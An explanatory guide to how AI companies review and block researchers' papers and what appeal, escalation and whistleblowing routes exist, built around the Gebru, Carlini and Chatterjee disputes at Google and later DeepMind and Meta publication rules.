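# Appeal rights and dissent channels for AI lab researchers whose papers are blocked

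## What it means for an AI company to block a paper

Companies that build AI models employ a large share of the field's researchers. Like university scientists, these researchers submit papers to conferences and journals or post them on public preprint servers, but they need their employer's permission first. In a process called publication review, company staff read the paper and decide whether it may be released, when, and in what form.

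Most papers seem to get through company review. A paper counts as blocked when the company refuses it, holds it without an end date, or will allow it only with changes or name removals that the authors reject. An author may then want to know who made the decision and why, and to have someone else review it. Whether either is possible depends mostly on the company.

### From draft to decision

AI companies publish little about how their reviews work, and most of the public detail comes from reporters who saw Google's internal correspondence. Companies differ and the stages overlap, but typically the author submits a draft, often close to a conference deadline, and a research manager reads it for quality. Lawyers check for trade secrets, inventions the company has yet to patent, and sentences that could cause trouble in court. Policy and communications staff also read papers on delicate subjects,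 and safety or security staff ought to read any paper that could help someone do harm.

In 2020, Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its standard review, which already covered trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. The list had dozens of topics, including China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Because the consultation came before the research, a scientist who dropped a project at that stage would have no paper to appeal about.

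Public descriptions of the safety step are less detailed. According to an Anthropic researcher, the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and sends hard cases to a formal review. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a set of recommendations to AI labs, proposes a more definite process, with boards drawn from safety and security teams and a questionnaire on catastrophic risk for authors to complete before publication.

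Companies probably approve most papers outright. Google said in 2021 that most papers would need no extra vetting, and Jeff Dean, its head of AI research at the time, counted more than 200 papers on responsible AI in one year. Neither figure is an approval rate, and nobody outside Google has one.

A company can also require edits to a paper, which may be small or may change its message. Reuters saw a draft on recommendation systems (the software that picks what YouTube shows next) that raised concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The published version described the same systems as promoting accurate information and fairness.

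The best-documented edits concern a paper showing that language models can leak personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before it was cleared. Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) quotes an email in which a co-author, Nicholas Carlini, told hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" changes. By Carlini's account, the researchers had to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and remove the words "breach" and "sensitive" along with references to Google technology. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected legal terms used inaccurately. That explanation fits "breach" fairly well but is harder to apply to "concerns".

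A company can also have researchers' names removed from a paper. The recommendation paper dropped every reference to Google products, and its final version did not credit any Google researchers, for reasons Reuters could not establish. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had recently fired as co-lead of its ethical AI team, said through an attorney in 2021 that the company had ordered Mitchell's name removed from the paper behind its 2020 dispute with the researcher Timnit Gebru.

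A company can delay a paper without blocking it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Such an embargo is not a block because it has an end date, but the authors can still lose their claim to have been first.

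Then there is refusal, where the company simply says no.

It is not always clear whether a paper counts as blocked. If an author dislikes the edits but accepts them to make a deadline, the paper is no longer blocked. A reviewer who lets the deadline pass without replying has in practice refused the paper, though no one has made a decision that the author could contest.

### The grounds for blocking

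Reviewers stop papers for different kinds of reason, and what an author can usefully argue depends on which kind it is.

When a company blocks a paper on hazard grounds, its concern is that others could use the content to do harm. For example, a safety team might refuse a paper because its appendix lists prompts that reliably get a chatbot to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Biology has had real disputes of this sort. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes a journal's decision in 2018 to publish a method for synthesising horsepox, over the objections of microbiologists who feared that it could help someone bring back smallpox.

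A company blocks a paper on commercial grounds to protect trade secrets or a competitive advantage. For example, a manager might hold a paper because it describes the mixture of training data that made the company's next model cheaper to build. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists gave the *Financial Times* this kind of reason for the lab's stricter vetting. Concern for trade secrets also led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about them, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

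Reputational grounds for blocking a paper concern how the findings make the company or its products look. For example, a communications reviewer might want the authors to delete a chart showing that the company's assistant gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English.

An appeal would raise different questions for each of these papers. The researcher who wrote the training-data paper can point out that a rival has already published the same mixture, so there is no secret left to keep, or can offer to wait until the model ships. The company is also a reasonable judge of its own commercial interests. With the pathogen prompts, the people at risk are strangers who have no say in the decision, and nobody can recall a paper once others have copied it. The second reader in that case needs technical expertise, and the likely remedy is to cut the appendix. The Spanish-language chart may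 be entirely accurate and harmless to everyone except the company, and a second reader from the communications department would have a stake in the outcome.

In practice, the grounds for blocking a paper overlap. The DeepMind restrictions, as Nolan describes them, made it harder to publish both work that revealed commercially valuable techniques and work that exposed product weaknesses. Hazard and commercial grounds can coincide almost completely. A result that would help everyone build more capable models faster is dangerous if you worry about the pace of AI, and it would also be useful to competitors. A company can therefore truthfully cite the hazard even when it blocked the paper for commercial reasons. An author cannot check for this without knowing which passages the reviewers objected to and on what grounds.

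Reviewers also raise objections common to any peer review, such as a wrong figure or a missing citation, and the author can usually resolve them by fixing the paper. They become a matter for appeal when the author fixes the error and the company still refuses to allow publication, or when the company calls something an error that the author considers the paper's finding.

### Appeals and the things that resemble them

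People inside companies use "appeal" loosely, for anything from talking to their boss to writing to a newspaper. The channels differ in who decides and whether that person can reverse the block.

| Channel | Who decides | Can that person reverse the block? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Someone other than the first decision-maker, who has to decide again | Yes |
| Escalation | A more senior person, if that person chooses to take the matter up | Often, but with no duty to decide |
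| Mediation by an ombudsperson | Nobody; a neutral, confidential officer hears the complaint and looks for a settlement | Usually not |
| Whistleblowing | A compliance officer, board or regulator, on whether there is wrongdoing or danger | Not normally; the decision is about the wrongdoing |
| Public dissent | Nobody with authority over the paper | No; it can only put pressure on those who can |

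An appeal in the strict sense obliges somebody to answer. Escalation is the option most easily mistaken for one, because a vice-president can release a paper. But a vice-president can also leave the email unanswered, and the author then has no decision and no grounds for complaint.

Whistleblower channels are better developed than any process for disputing a blocked paper, but they handle different complaints. AIWI, a group that campaigns for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes one such channel in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It takes reports of suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risk. Reports go to the officer in charge of that framework, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. A researcher whose paper on biased medical advice has been held up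 for a year could not use this channel unless the block itself breached the framework.

Carlini's email to hundreds of colleagues was also dissent, though it stayed inside the company until Reuters saw it. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covers an open letter in which current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind urged AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". If a company has no appeal process, it is unclear what a researcher whose paper is blocked must try first to meet that condition.

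### Why the company starts with the upper hand

Under the US Copyright Act, a paper that an employee writes as part of the job is normally a "work made for hire". The employer counts as its legal author and owns the copyright unless a signed agreement provides otherwise. British law also makes the employer the first owner by default, which matters for DeepMind's staff in London. Microsoft Research assumes company ownership in its open access policy, which authorises researchers to sign standard publishing agreements "on behalf of Microsoft" for the copyright in their articles.

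Copyright covers a paper's wording, not its ideas, so in principle a researcher could write the findings up again from scratch. Confidentiality duties rule out most such rewriting. Employment contracts commonly bar staff from disclosing non-public information, and a company can sue over the loss of a trade secret. Some contracts also forbid criticism of the company. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, from November 2026, describes DeepMind staff petitioning against such a non-disparagement clause, which as written applies even after they leave. Google told *The Washington Post* that it does not plan to enforce the clause against people who have left, and it has begun dropping it from new contracts.

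The First Amendment restrains governments, so it generally does not help a researcher whose private employer blocks a paper. A federal agency that suppresses an employee's writing may have to answer a constitutional claim, though government prepublication review has its own rules. At a private company, a right to appeal has to come from company policy, a contract or a statute. Policy is the easiest of these to grant and to take back. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to change its open access policy at any time.

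People disagree about whether a company should offer an appeal when the law doesn't require one. Some argue that the employer sets the terms, and a scientist who dislikes them can work elsewhere. Others reply that companies publish partly to earn scientific credibility, and readers can't fully credit a body of work if they don't know which findings the employer removed.

Some scientists do leave for other employers. Nolan reports that DeepMind went from about twelve research and engineering hires per departure in 2023 to about two in 2026, and the data firm behind the figures suggests that tighter publication rules weakened one of the lab's attractions. But the DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan also cited pay at rival companies, low morale and the chance to own stock in companies about to go public, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the publication rules. A blocked paper stays with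 the company even if the scientist who wrote it leaves.

### What the labs have made public

A search of the public record up to December 2026 found no appeal procedure for papers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft. Any of these companies could still have one, either unpublished or in a public document that nobody has remarked on.

The companies' public documents mostly cover matters other than paper review. In the statement of philosophy on its page *We're driven by unrelenting curiosities*, Google Research promises researchers freedom in choosing their work and praises sharing it, but doesn't mention any review. Microsoft's policy covers copyright and depositing copies of finished articles, but not who clears them or how to contest a refusal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is about catastrophic risks from the company's models, and its table of contents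 has no section on staff papers. OpenAI has had a public policy on raising concerns since October 2024, but it is a whistleblowing policy.

The public evidence about Meta is a press report, The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*, which describes an additional review the company imposed on FAIR, its fundamental research lab. Six people familiar with the matter said some members saw it as a new restriction on their freedom to share work. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, talked to colleagues about possibly quitting as its chief scientist.

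The lack of a public appeal route for papers doesn't show that a company has none, since any of the five companies could have one on an internal site. Google kept its sensitive-topics rules on internal webpages, and the public learned of them only through Reuters. Whistleblowing policies are a closer parallel. The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) let companies report a public policy, a non-public one or none. Anthropic reported a non-public policy in November 2025 and published part of it a month later.

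Researchers already on staff can look up the company's policy on blocking papers or ask about it. Someone considering a job offer doesn't have that access and would do well to ask before signing, while they can still negotiate the contract.

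## Finding out what was decided and why

Before authors can challenge a block, they have to know that it exists, who imposed it, and why. Companies don't always tell them. In the best-documented case, Google's 2020 dispute with Timnit Gebru, she offered to take her name off the paper if the company would explain who had reviewed it and how.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) is the fullest account. It relies heavily on Gebru's recollections and notes, so some of the detail comes only from her side.

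Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In September 2020 she wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about the ethics of large language models. They decided to write a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* reported no new experiments, but surveyed earlier work on the energy that training consumes and on the racist and sexist text in training sets too large for anyone to check. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, it also warned that fluent text could fool people, and that companies were putting too much research effort into models that manipulate language without understanding it. Google had a stake in the subject because it was already using its own language model, BERT, in its search engine.

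Many people at the company knew about the paper early. When Gebru mentioned the draft to Jeff Dean in October, he replied that it was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it. Marian Croak, an executive on an internal review panel, asked for a copy. Gebru had also alerted the policy and communications staff before writing began. According to her email, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, they did nothing in two months but ask for updates.

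The paper then got its first approval, according to an open letter by Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff group that had organised a mass walkout in 2018. According to VentureBeat's (2020) report on the letter, nearly 30 colleagues assessed the paper, and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and a subject expert approved it. VentureBeat dates the approval to September, but Vice, reporting on the same letter, says Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and got approval a day later. The October date fits better because the collaboration only began in September.

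Six weeks later, on November 19, a video meeting appeared on Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it began. At the meeting Megan Kacholia, a vice-president and Bengio's boss, ordered her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Kacholia said that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about their objections. Gebru remembered the wording as "it has been decided". She had until November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, to comply. She said this deadline had nothing to do with the conference.

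Gebru heard the reasons a week later, but never received them in writing. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to Gebru and not to send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day, one day before the deadline. By her account, the document contained no specific edits. Its unnamed writers objected that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and they claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls described in the paper.

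Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still didn't know whose feedback it was. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had kept asking whether Google wanted her to add a section or remove one, and had written that she hoped for a conversation "rather than just further orders". The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names from it, but by Gebru's account, nobody responded to the points in her reply.

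On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was stable enough. The second went to an internal list for women in Google Brain, the AI lab that housed her team. In it, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

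Kacholia rejected the deal the next day and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the second email as conduct unfit for a Google manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

According to Reuters, a version of the paper still appeared online in January 2021, without Google's affiliation and with "Shmargaret Shmitchell" listed among its authors.

### Google's account and the staff letter

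Dean gave the first written reasons on December 3, the day after Gebru's exit, in an email to Google's research staff rather than to Gebru. In the email, which Platformer published, he wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although the company requires two weeks. He said that someone had approved the paper and the authors had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. According to Dean, a team from several departments then reviewed the paper and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", and the authors received feedback explaining why. He also named two people responsible for the outcome, referring to "the decision that Megan and I ultimately made".

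The staff who wrote the letter reject much of this. VentureBeat quotes them as saying that leadership gave the authors nothing in writing, no chance to discuss the objections with anyone involved, and no chance to revise, even though the conference's deadline for final versions was more than a month away. Dean's claim that the authors got feedback and the letter's claim that they got none in writing can both be true, since Bengio read the feedback aloud.

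If Vice has the dates right, both sides accept that the reviewers had about a day, but they disagree about whether Google normally held authors to the two-week rule. According to the letter's figures, which Vice says came from internal review data, most approvals happened just before the deadline and 41 percent happened after it. Gebru's supporters compiled those figures, but the figures are specific, and Dean's email has no example of Google withdrawing anyone else's paper for lateness. If 41 percent is even roughly right, lateness is a poor explanation for this block. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, argued in a tweet reproduced by Information Age (2020) that the easiest way to discriminate is to write stringent rules and then choose when, and against whom, to enforce them.

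Le Roux also questioned the quality standard, writing that Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean said the company aimed to be as rigorous as peer-reviewed journals. Perhaps Google applied a scholarly standard to only some papers, in which case an author could not know beforehand which kind of review to expect.

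As for the missing research, the draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review obtained a copy and found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink models and measure their biases, but argued that these were not enough. Bender said she was "very open" to adding more references. Missing citations are among the easiest faults to fix, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

The stated objections also changed over time:

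| Date | How Google stated the objection | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2020 | Bengio read it to Gebru | The paper is casual and too bleak, and Google's own systems avoid these pitfalls |
| December 3, 2020 | Dean's email to research staff | The authors ignored newer work on efficiency and on reducing bias |
| Early December 2020 | Dean's public statement, quoted by Information Age | Highlighting risks without ways to mitigate them "misses the mark" |
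| February 19, 2021 | Dean at a staff meeting, in a recording heard by Reuters | Citing environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" is a problem |

These versions are compatible, since someone who thinks a paper ignores the remedies will also find it bleak. But Dean's December email leaves out the ground that sounds most reputational, the claim that Google's own systems avoid the pitfalls. The strongest objection, that a figure was wrong by nearly a hundredfold, came last. Such an error would need correcting in any paper, whoever employed its authors. Gebru defended the citation, saying many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source. If both sides had had the disputed figure in November, they might have settled the question in an afternoon.

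Despite Dean's email, Simonite concluded six months later that it was still unclear exactly who had decided to quash the paper, or why. Google said its managers were reticent because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

That fear had some basis. Two months later Nicholas Carlini did just that with the lawyers' edits to his own paper, and they reached the press. But the fear mainly justifies withholding the reviewers' names, which journals routinely do while still sending authors the comments. Gebru could have revised her paper from an unsigned list of changes.

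### What authors learned from the sensitive-topics review

Nobody has established whether the Stochastic Parrots paper went through Google's "sensitive topics" review. Gebru described the process that stopped it as one she had never seen. Dave and Dastin, the Reuters reporters who first revealed the review, date its start to June 2020, citing three employees. On an internal page, the company explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Researchers who read the rules would have learned which departments to consult, but not much about what might get a paper blocked, since those four adjectives cover nearly anything a company could object to.

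Google was uneasy about some subjects before the formal review existed. Simonite reports that the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning, in 2016, was delayed for months while managers debated whether Google should enter that discussion. Mitchell's first paper at Google, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, required rounds of meetings with lawyers. One employee familiar with the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Researchers can't cite a pattern like that in an appeal, even if they have learned it from experience.

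Authors tended to find out more when Google wanted edits than when it wanted a paper withdrawn. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the recommendation-systems paper's authors to strike a positive tone, an instruction they could at least act on. In another case, company reviewers asked for a softer reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a paper on understanding a foreign language. The published version mentions using Google Translate in one sentence and fixing inaccurate translations in another, so readers have to guess that the two are connected.

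According to the email that Reuters saw, the lawyers changed the wording of Carlini's paper on leaked training data and required the authors to delete a finding that the model had leaked copyrighted content. Because the edits were specific, Carlini could list them for colleagues and Google could answer them. Outsiders can compare the answer with the list and form a view, but they can't do the same for the document that Bengio read aloud.

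In February 2021 Dean told the Google staff meeting that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He said that Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, would clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, announced a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and help scientists through the reviews, due by the end of June. In a memo that closed the internal investigation into Gebru's departure, Dean admitted that the process had too many intersecting parts and that it wasn't always clear what counted as sensitive. According to NDTV, he promised a more unified process, with guidance on what steps were needed and "who is accountable at each step".

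The last of these promises would have helped Gebru most, since it would give an author a name. But the reported plans included neither written reasons nor a right to reply to the reviewers. The plans also increased the number of people who could object. A Google source later said that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal experts.

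In April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal also called on industry researchers to tell readers who had vetted their work and how. This would help people judge the papers that companies release, but it wouldn't help with blocked papers, because the statement would be printed in the paper itself.

### DeepMind and Meta in 2025

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Gebru's old lab, in 2023. Two years later, the complaints about publication came from DeepMind. The *Financial Times* report of April 2025 that revealed the six-month embargo also said that researchers now needed multiple approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

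If four people must approve a paper and one hasn't answered, the author should find out who that is before arguing about anything.

The report also mentions papers that DeepMind blocked entirely. According to ITdaily's retelling, *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about the company's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. DeepMind also sometimes blocked work that revealed vulnerabilities in other AI systems, to avoid appearing "hostile".

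If you don't know why your paper was blocked, you could spend months on the wrong remedy. Suppose you had written one of those vulnerability papers. If your managers worry that criminals will use the flaw, you can report it privately to the other company and publish after a fix. If they worry that Google will seem to be attacking a competitor, a private report may not help at all, and you might do better to test several companies' models, including Google's.

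DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research and acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily's summary of the reply does not cover what the lab tells an author whose paper it blocks. Current and former staff describe rules and frustrations, and one researcher calls being unable to publish a "career killer", but their accounts also leave out whether authors received any reasons.

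Researchers may also hold back papers themselves. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the lab releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and it introduced the design underlying modern language models. A researcher who believes the lab would not release such a paper may never submit one.

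There is even less public evidence about Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* also covers the added review at Meta's FAIR lab, but doesn't describe a blocked paper or what its authors were told. LeCun considered stepping down, but that is weak evidence about the review, because he was partly reacting to Meta's appointment of someone else as chief scientist of its superintelligence labs.

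### What to ask for in writing

An author who learns that a paper is in trouble should reply the same day, while the people involved still remember what they decided. The message can be short and friendly. For example:

*Thanks for letting me know. Could you confirm whether the paper is refused, on hold until a particular date, or fine to release with changes? Who made that decision? Which passages are the problem, is the concern safety, confidentiality or how the company comes across, and what change to each passage would settle it? Who will read my response, and by when do you need it?*

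The first question requires managers to choose between outcomes they may prefer to leave vague, since "not yet" could mean next week or never. For the second, the author should ask who can release the paper, and needn't insist on the reviewers' names. Gebru asked who the reviewers were, and Dean described this in his email as a demand to identify everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, which made it easier to refuse.

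The most important question is which passages the company objects to, because an author can't do much with a comment like "too bleak". If the company says "Section 3 cites an energy figure that is about a hundred times too high; replace it with this one", the author can accept the change or dispute it with evidence. If the company says its reasons are legally privileged, the author can still ask for the required changes without the legal advice behind them. Google's lawyers, for example, specified their changes to Carlini's paper.

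If the paper already had approval, researchers can also ask what has changed since. If the company is relying on a procedural rule, such as two weeks' notice, they can ask whether it applies that rule to everyone. If some of the paper's authors work elsewhere, researchers can ask whether those authors may publish it without the names of the company's employees. "Stochastic Parrots" could still be published because of this last option.

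It is better to keep a request for reasons separate from any talk of resigning. Gebru put her questions about the review and her terms for staying in the same email, and Google responded by ending her employment. We can't know whether asking only for reasons would have worked better, since her earlier request, in the six-page reply, had been unsuccessful.

If the answer comes only by phone, the author can send back a written summary: "This is what I understood from our call; please correct anything I have wrong." If the manager doesn't reply, the summary is still a dated record that the company had a chance to correct, but it doesn't show that the manager agreed.

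Such records are hard to keep safely. Gebru lost access to her work account when she left. Mitchell ran a script to retrieve notes about alleged discrimination from a corporate email account, and Google fired her, alleging among other violations that she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Researchers may therefore lose access to records on their employer's systems when they leave, and may be fired for taking copies home. Anyone who expects a serious dispute should see an employment lawyer before copying anything.

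A decision is hard to challenge without written reasons. A second reader who hasn't been told the objection has nothing specific to test, and will find it safest to trust colleagues who presumably had a reason. The author can't show that a revision fixed the problem if nobody recorded what it was. Unequal treatment is also hard to prove. Gebru's supporters could test the two-week rule against internal data because Dean had named the rule, but no one could do the same with wording as vague as "casually".

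The company can also change its reasons as the author answers them. Suppose it blocks a paper for revealing a secret training method, and the researcher shows that a rival has already published the method. The company can then say that its real concern was safety and, once the researcher removes the risky appendix, that the paper was never good enough. Each objection might be honest, but unless someone wrote down the first one, the researcher can't show that the reason changed.

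## Asking for a second decision inside the company

Once authors know who blocked a paper and why, they can ask for a second decision. The labs have published no appeal procedure for papers, so authors work up the hierarchy, starting with the original reviewers and ending, in rare cases, with the board. The best-documented attempt was at Google in 2021 and 2022, when a group of researchers tried to publish a paper disputing the company's own work on computer chips. Unlike Gebru, they got a committee to consider their case.

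Most of the detail comes from the *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), filed by Satrajit Chatterjee, the manager who led the group. He swore to it under penalty of perjury, but it is one side's allegations.

### The dispute over Google's chip research

In April 2020, a Google team led by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini posted a paper on floorplanning, the step in chip design that decides where the large components go. Their method used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. They reported that the method produced "superhuman or comparable" layouts in under six hours. Jeff Dean was the paper's most senior author.

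Chatterjee had a doctorate in computer science, specialising in chip-design software, and had worked at Intel. According to The New York Times' *Another Firing Among Google’s A.I. Brain Trust, and More Discord* (2022), Google asked him to assess whether it could sell or license the method to a chip-design company. By his account, his team found that the method wasn't clearly better than commercial tools, and that Google's comparison had been unfair to those tools. Engineers tuned Google's method for each chip design but ran the commercial tools on default settings. More than a third of one tool's runs failed to finish, and Google's team counted those as losses without finding out why they failed.

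That October, Chatterjee emailed Dean and the lead researchers a further result showing that simulated annealing reliably beat the new method. This decades-old technique makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help.

Google was also discussing a cloud contract worth about $120 million with a company that made one of the commercial tools. Chatterjee warned his managers that overstating the chip results to this company could amount to fraud. In November he sent a memo to several senior people, including Megan Kacholia and Samy Bengio, who would soon be involved in the Gebru dispute. Bengio accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs. Eli Collins, a vice-president of product management, defended him as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling to a partner, and Kacholia agreed.

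The email argument ended with a proposal for a study to reconcile the two teams' results. Chatterjee's team circulated the study inside Google in March 2021. The two methods did about equally well on most parts of a chip, but simulated annealing was faster, and better on the crowded parts. A member of the original team reproduced the results. Such a study is a good way to settle a technical dispute, but as far as the complaint shows, nobody had agreed in advance what Google would do about its published claims if the study contradicted them.

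By then Employee Relations, the Google department that handles complaints about staff, was investigating Chatterjee's conduct. In April 2021 Collins delivered a written warning to him for an unprofessional tone and "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and ruled out a promotion that year. Chatterjee says the investigators never asked him about the substance of his fraud concerns.

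*Nature* published a revised version of the chip paper in June 2021. According to The New York Times, Google had removed two authors who had worked closely with Chatterjee and shared his doubts. Some researchers believed the paper hadn't gone through the approval process that Dean had called necessary after Gebru's firing. Google and Goldie said the changes from the earlier paper didn't require full approval. That would be reasonable for a light revision, but a reviewer might well have asked why two authors were no longer listed.

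### The resolution committee

Four days after *Nature* published the paper, Chatterjee wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and to two of his own superiors. He asked for Dean to step back from the matter because of a conflict of interest, and for permission to post the study's limitations on an internal mailing list. Jay Yagnik, a vice-president who reported to Dean, asked him not to post them and said he wouldn't investigate the paper's authors for misconduct. The complaint describes no reply from Pichai.

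Google allowed Chatterjee, a few colleagues and some outside scientists to work on a rebuttal, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Design*. They reported that RePlAce, an academic program, beat Google's method by 26 percent on wire length, a standard early measure of a layout's quality, with about 100,000 times less computation. Simulated annealing also beat Google's method in six hours, even when they trained Google's method on the same designs for 48 hours beforehand.

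The group asked for permission to publish around November 1, 2021, and Yagnik set up a "resolution committee" for the group's paper. The committee's chair, Jon Orwant, reported up to Dean, who was a co-author of the paper it criticized. Chatterjee told Yagnik that the committee wasn't independent, and Yagnik refused to set up another.

The committee took nearly five months. An email from Chatterjee in February suggests that it wanted more experiments first. That may have been a fair request, since researchers who accuse colleagues of a bad comparison should make a sound one themselves. Meanwhile, the *Nature* paper stood unchallenged, and people who answered to one of its authors were deciding how much more evidence its critics needed.

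In early March, Orwant told Chatterjee that the committee wouldn't examine how the *Nature* authors had behaved, and referred him to Employee Relations. Eleven days later, Employee Relations contacted Chatterjee for the third time about his own behaviour. The second inquiry had cleared him. He believes the third was about whether he had said "fraud" at a committee meeting, and says he had taken care not to.

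On March 23, 2022, the committee refused to let the group publish. Chatterjee said he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google fired him. The complaint dates the firing to May 23, which must be a mistake because he had already sued on May 6, and press reports date it to March. If the intended date was March 23, Google fired him on the day of the refusal.

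One of Chatterjee's co-authors, Amir Yazdanbakhsh, may also have been penalized for the paper. The complaint alleges that in April 2022 Yazdanbakhsh's manager, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told him he wouldn't get a promotion because he had spent considerable time on the rebuttal "despite guidance to focus his efforts elsewhere". Chatterjee alleges this "upon information and belief", which means he doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

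### Google's reasons and the lawsuit

Zoubin Ghahramani, by then a Google vice-president, told The New York Times that the company had "rigorously investigated the technical claims" and that the paper "did not meet our standards for publication", but he didn't name a fault in it. Google said it had "terminated" Chatterjee "with cause" and declined to elaborate.

Goldie said Chatterjee had asked to manage the chip project in 2019 and the team had declined. She said that when he later criticised the work, he couldn't substantiate his complaints and ignored the evidence against them. She called his conduct a "campaign of misinformation". According to *Google faces internal battle over research on AI to speed chip design*, a Reuters report reprinted by The Standard, colleagues had accused him of harassing behaviour, which his lawyer denied.

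Whether Chatterjee was right about the experiments and whether he treated colleagues badly were separate questions. A committee judging only the paper wouldn't have needed to answer the second.

Chatterjee sued Google under a California law that forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report suspected law-breaking, including to their own superiors. He alleges that Google retaliated by warning him, firing him and subjecting him to hostile conditions at work. His complaint expressly excludes the refusal to publish, in its footnotes, so the lawsuit won't settle whether Google should have released the paper.

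Google won dismissal of some of the original claims. Bloomberg News' *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) reports that in July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively allowed the whistleblower and wrongful termination claims to proceed. Google had argued that the case was an internal matter, "a disagreement between scientists". Chung replied that this assumed an internal personnel matter could never also be a report of unlawful conduct. The ruling addressed whether Chatterjee had stated a valid claim, not whether his allegations were true. A limited search found no later ruling, trial or settlement.

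### How the findings became public

After the committee's refusal, someone anonymously posted a draft of the rebuttal in March 2022, and two Google workers confirmed to Reuters that it was authentic. Chatterjee says he didn't leak it and doesn't know who did.

Outside specialists could then compare the two papers. Patrick Madden, who works on chip design at Binghamton University, told Reuters he had never before seen a paper without a good comparison point, such as a standard test anyone in the field can run. In The Standard's version of the story, Google replied that a comparison with a human designer was more relevant, and that software licences had prevented it from mentioning tests.

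In 2023 Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, presented his group's evaluation of Google's method at a conference. Communications of the ACM (2023) suggested that the talk could bring the argument into the open, since some experts had avoided speaking publicly because of Google's influence over research resources. Kahng's group had rebuilt the method and found that it didn't outperform existing ones. Google's researchers objected that the test left out advance training and used too little computing power. The group then added advance training and more computing power, and reached much the same conclusion.

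*Nature* investigated the paper and in September 2024 published an addendum with more detail about the method, but didn't retract it. Google says it has used the method to build chips for its data centres. That shows the method works, but not that it beats the alternatives. In a later report by *Communications of the ACM*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi said that the research community could neither verify Google's claims nor call them wrong.

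It is hard to believe that no version of the paper was worth releasing, since specialists spent years on the question the rebuttal raised. The committee may still have had sound objections to the draft it saw.

### Whom to ask, in order

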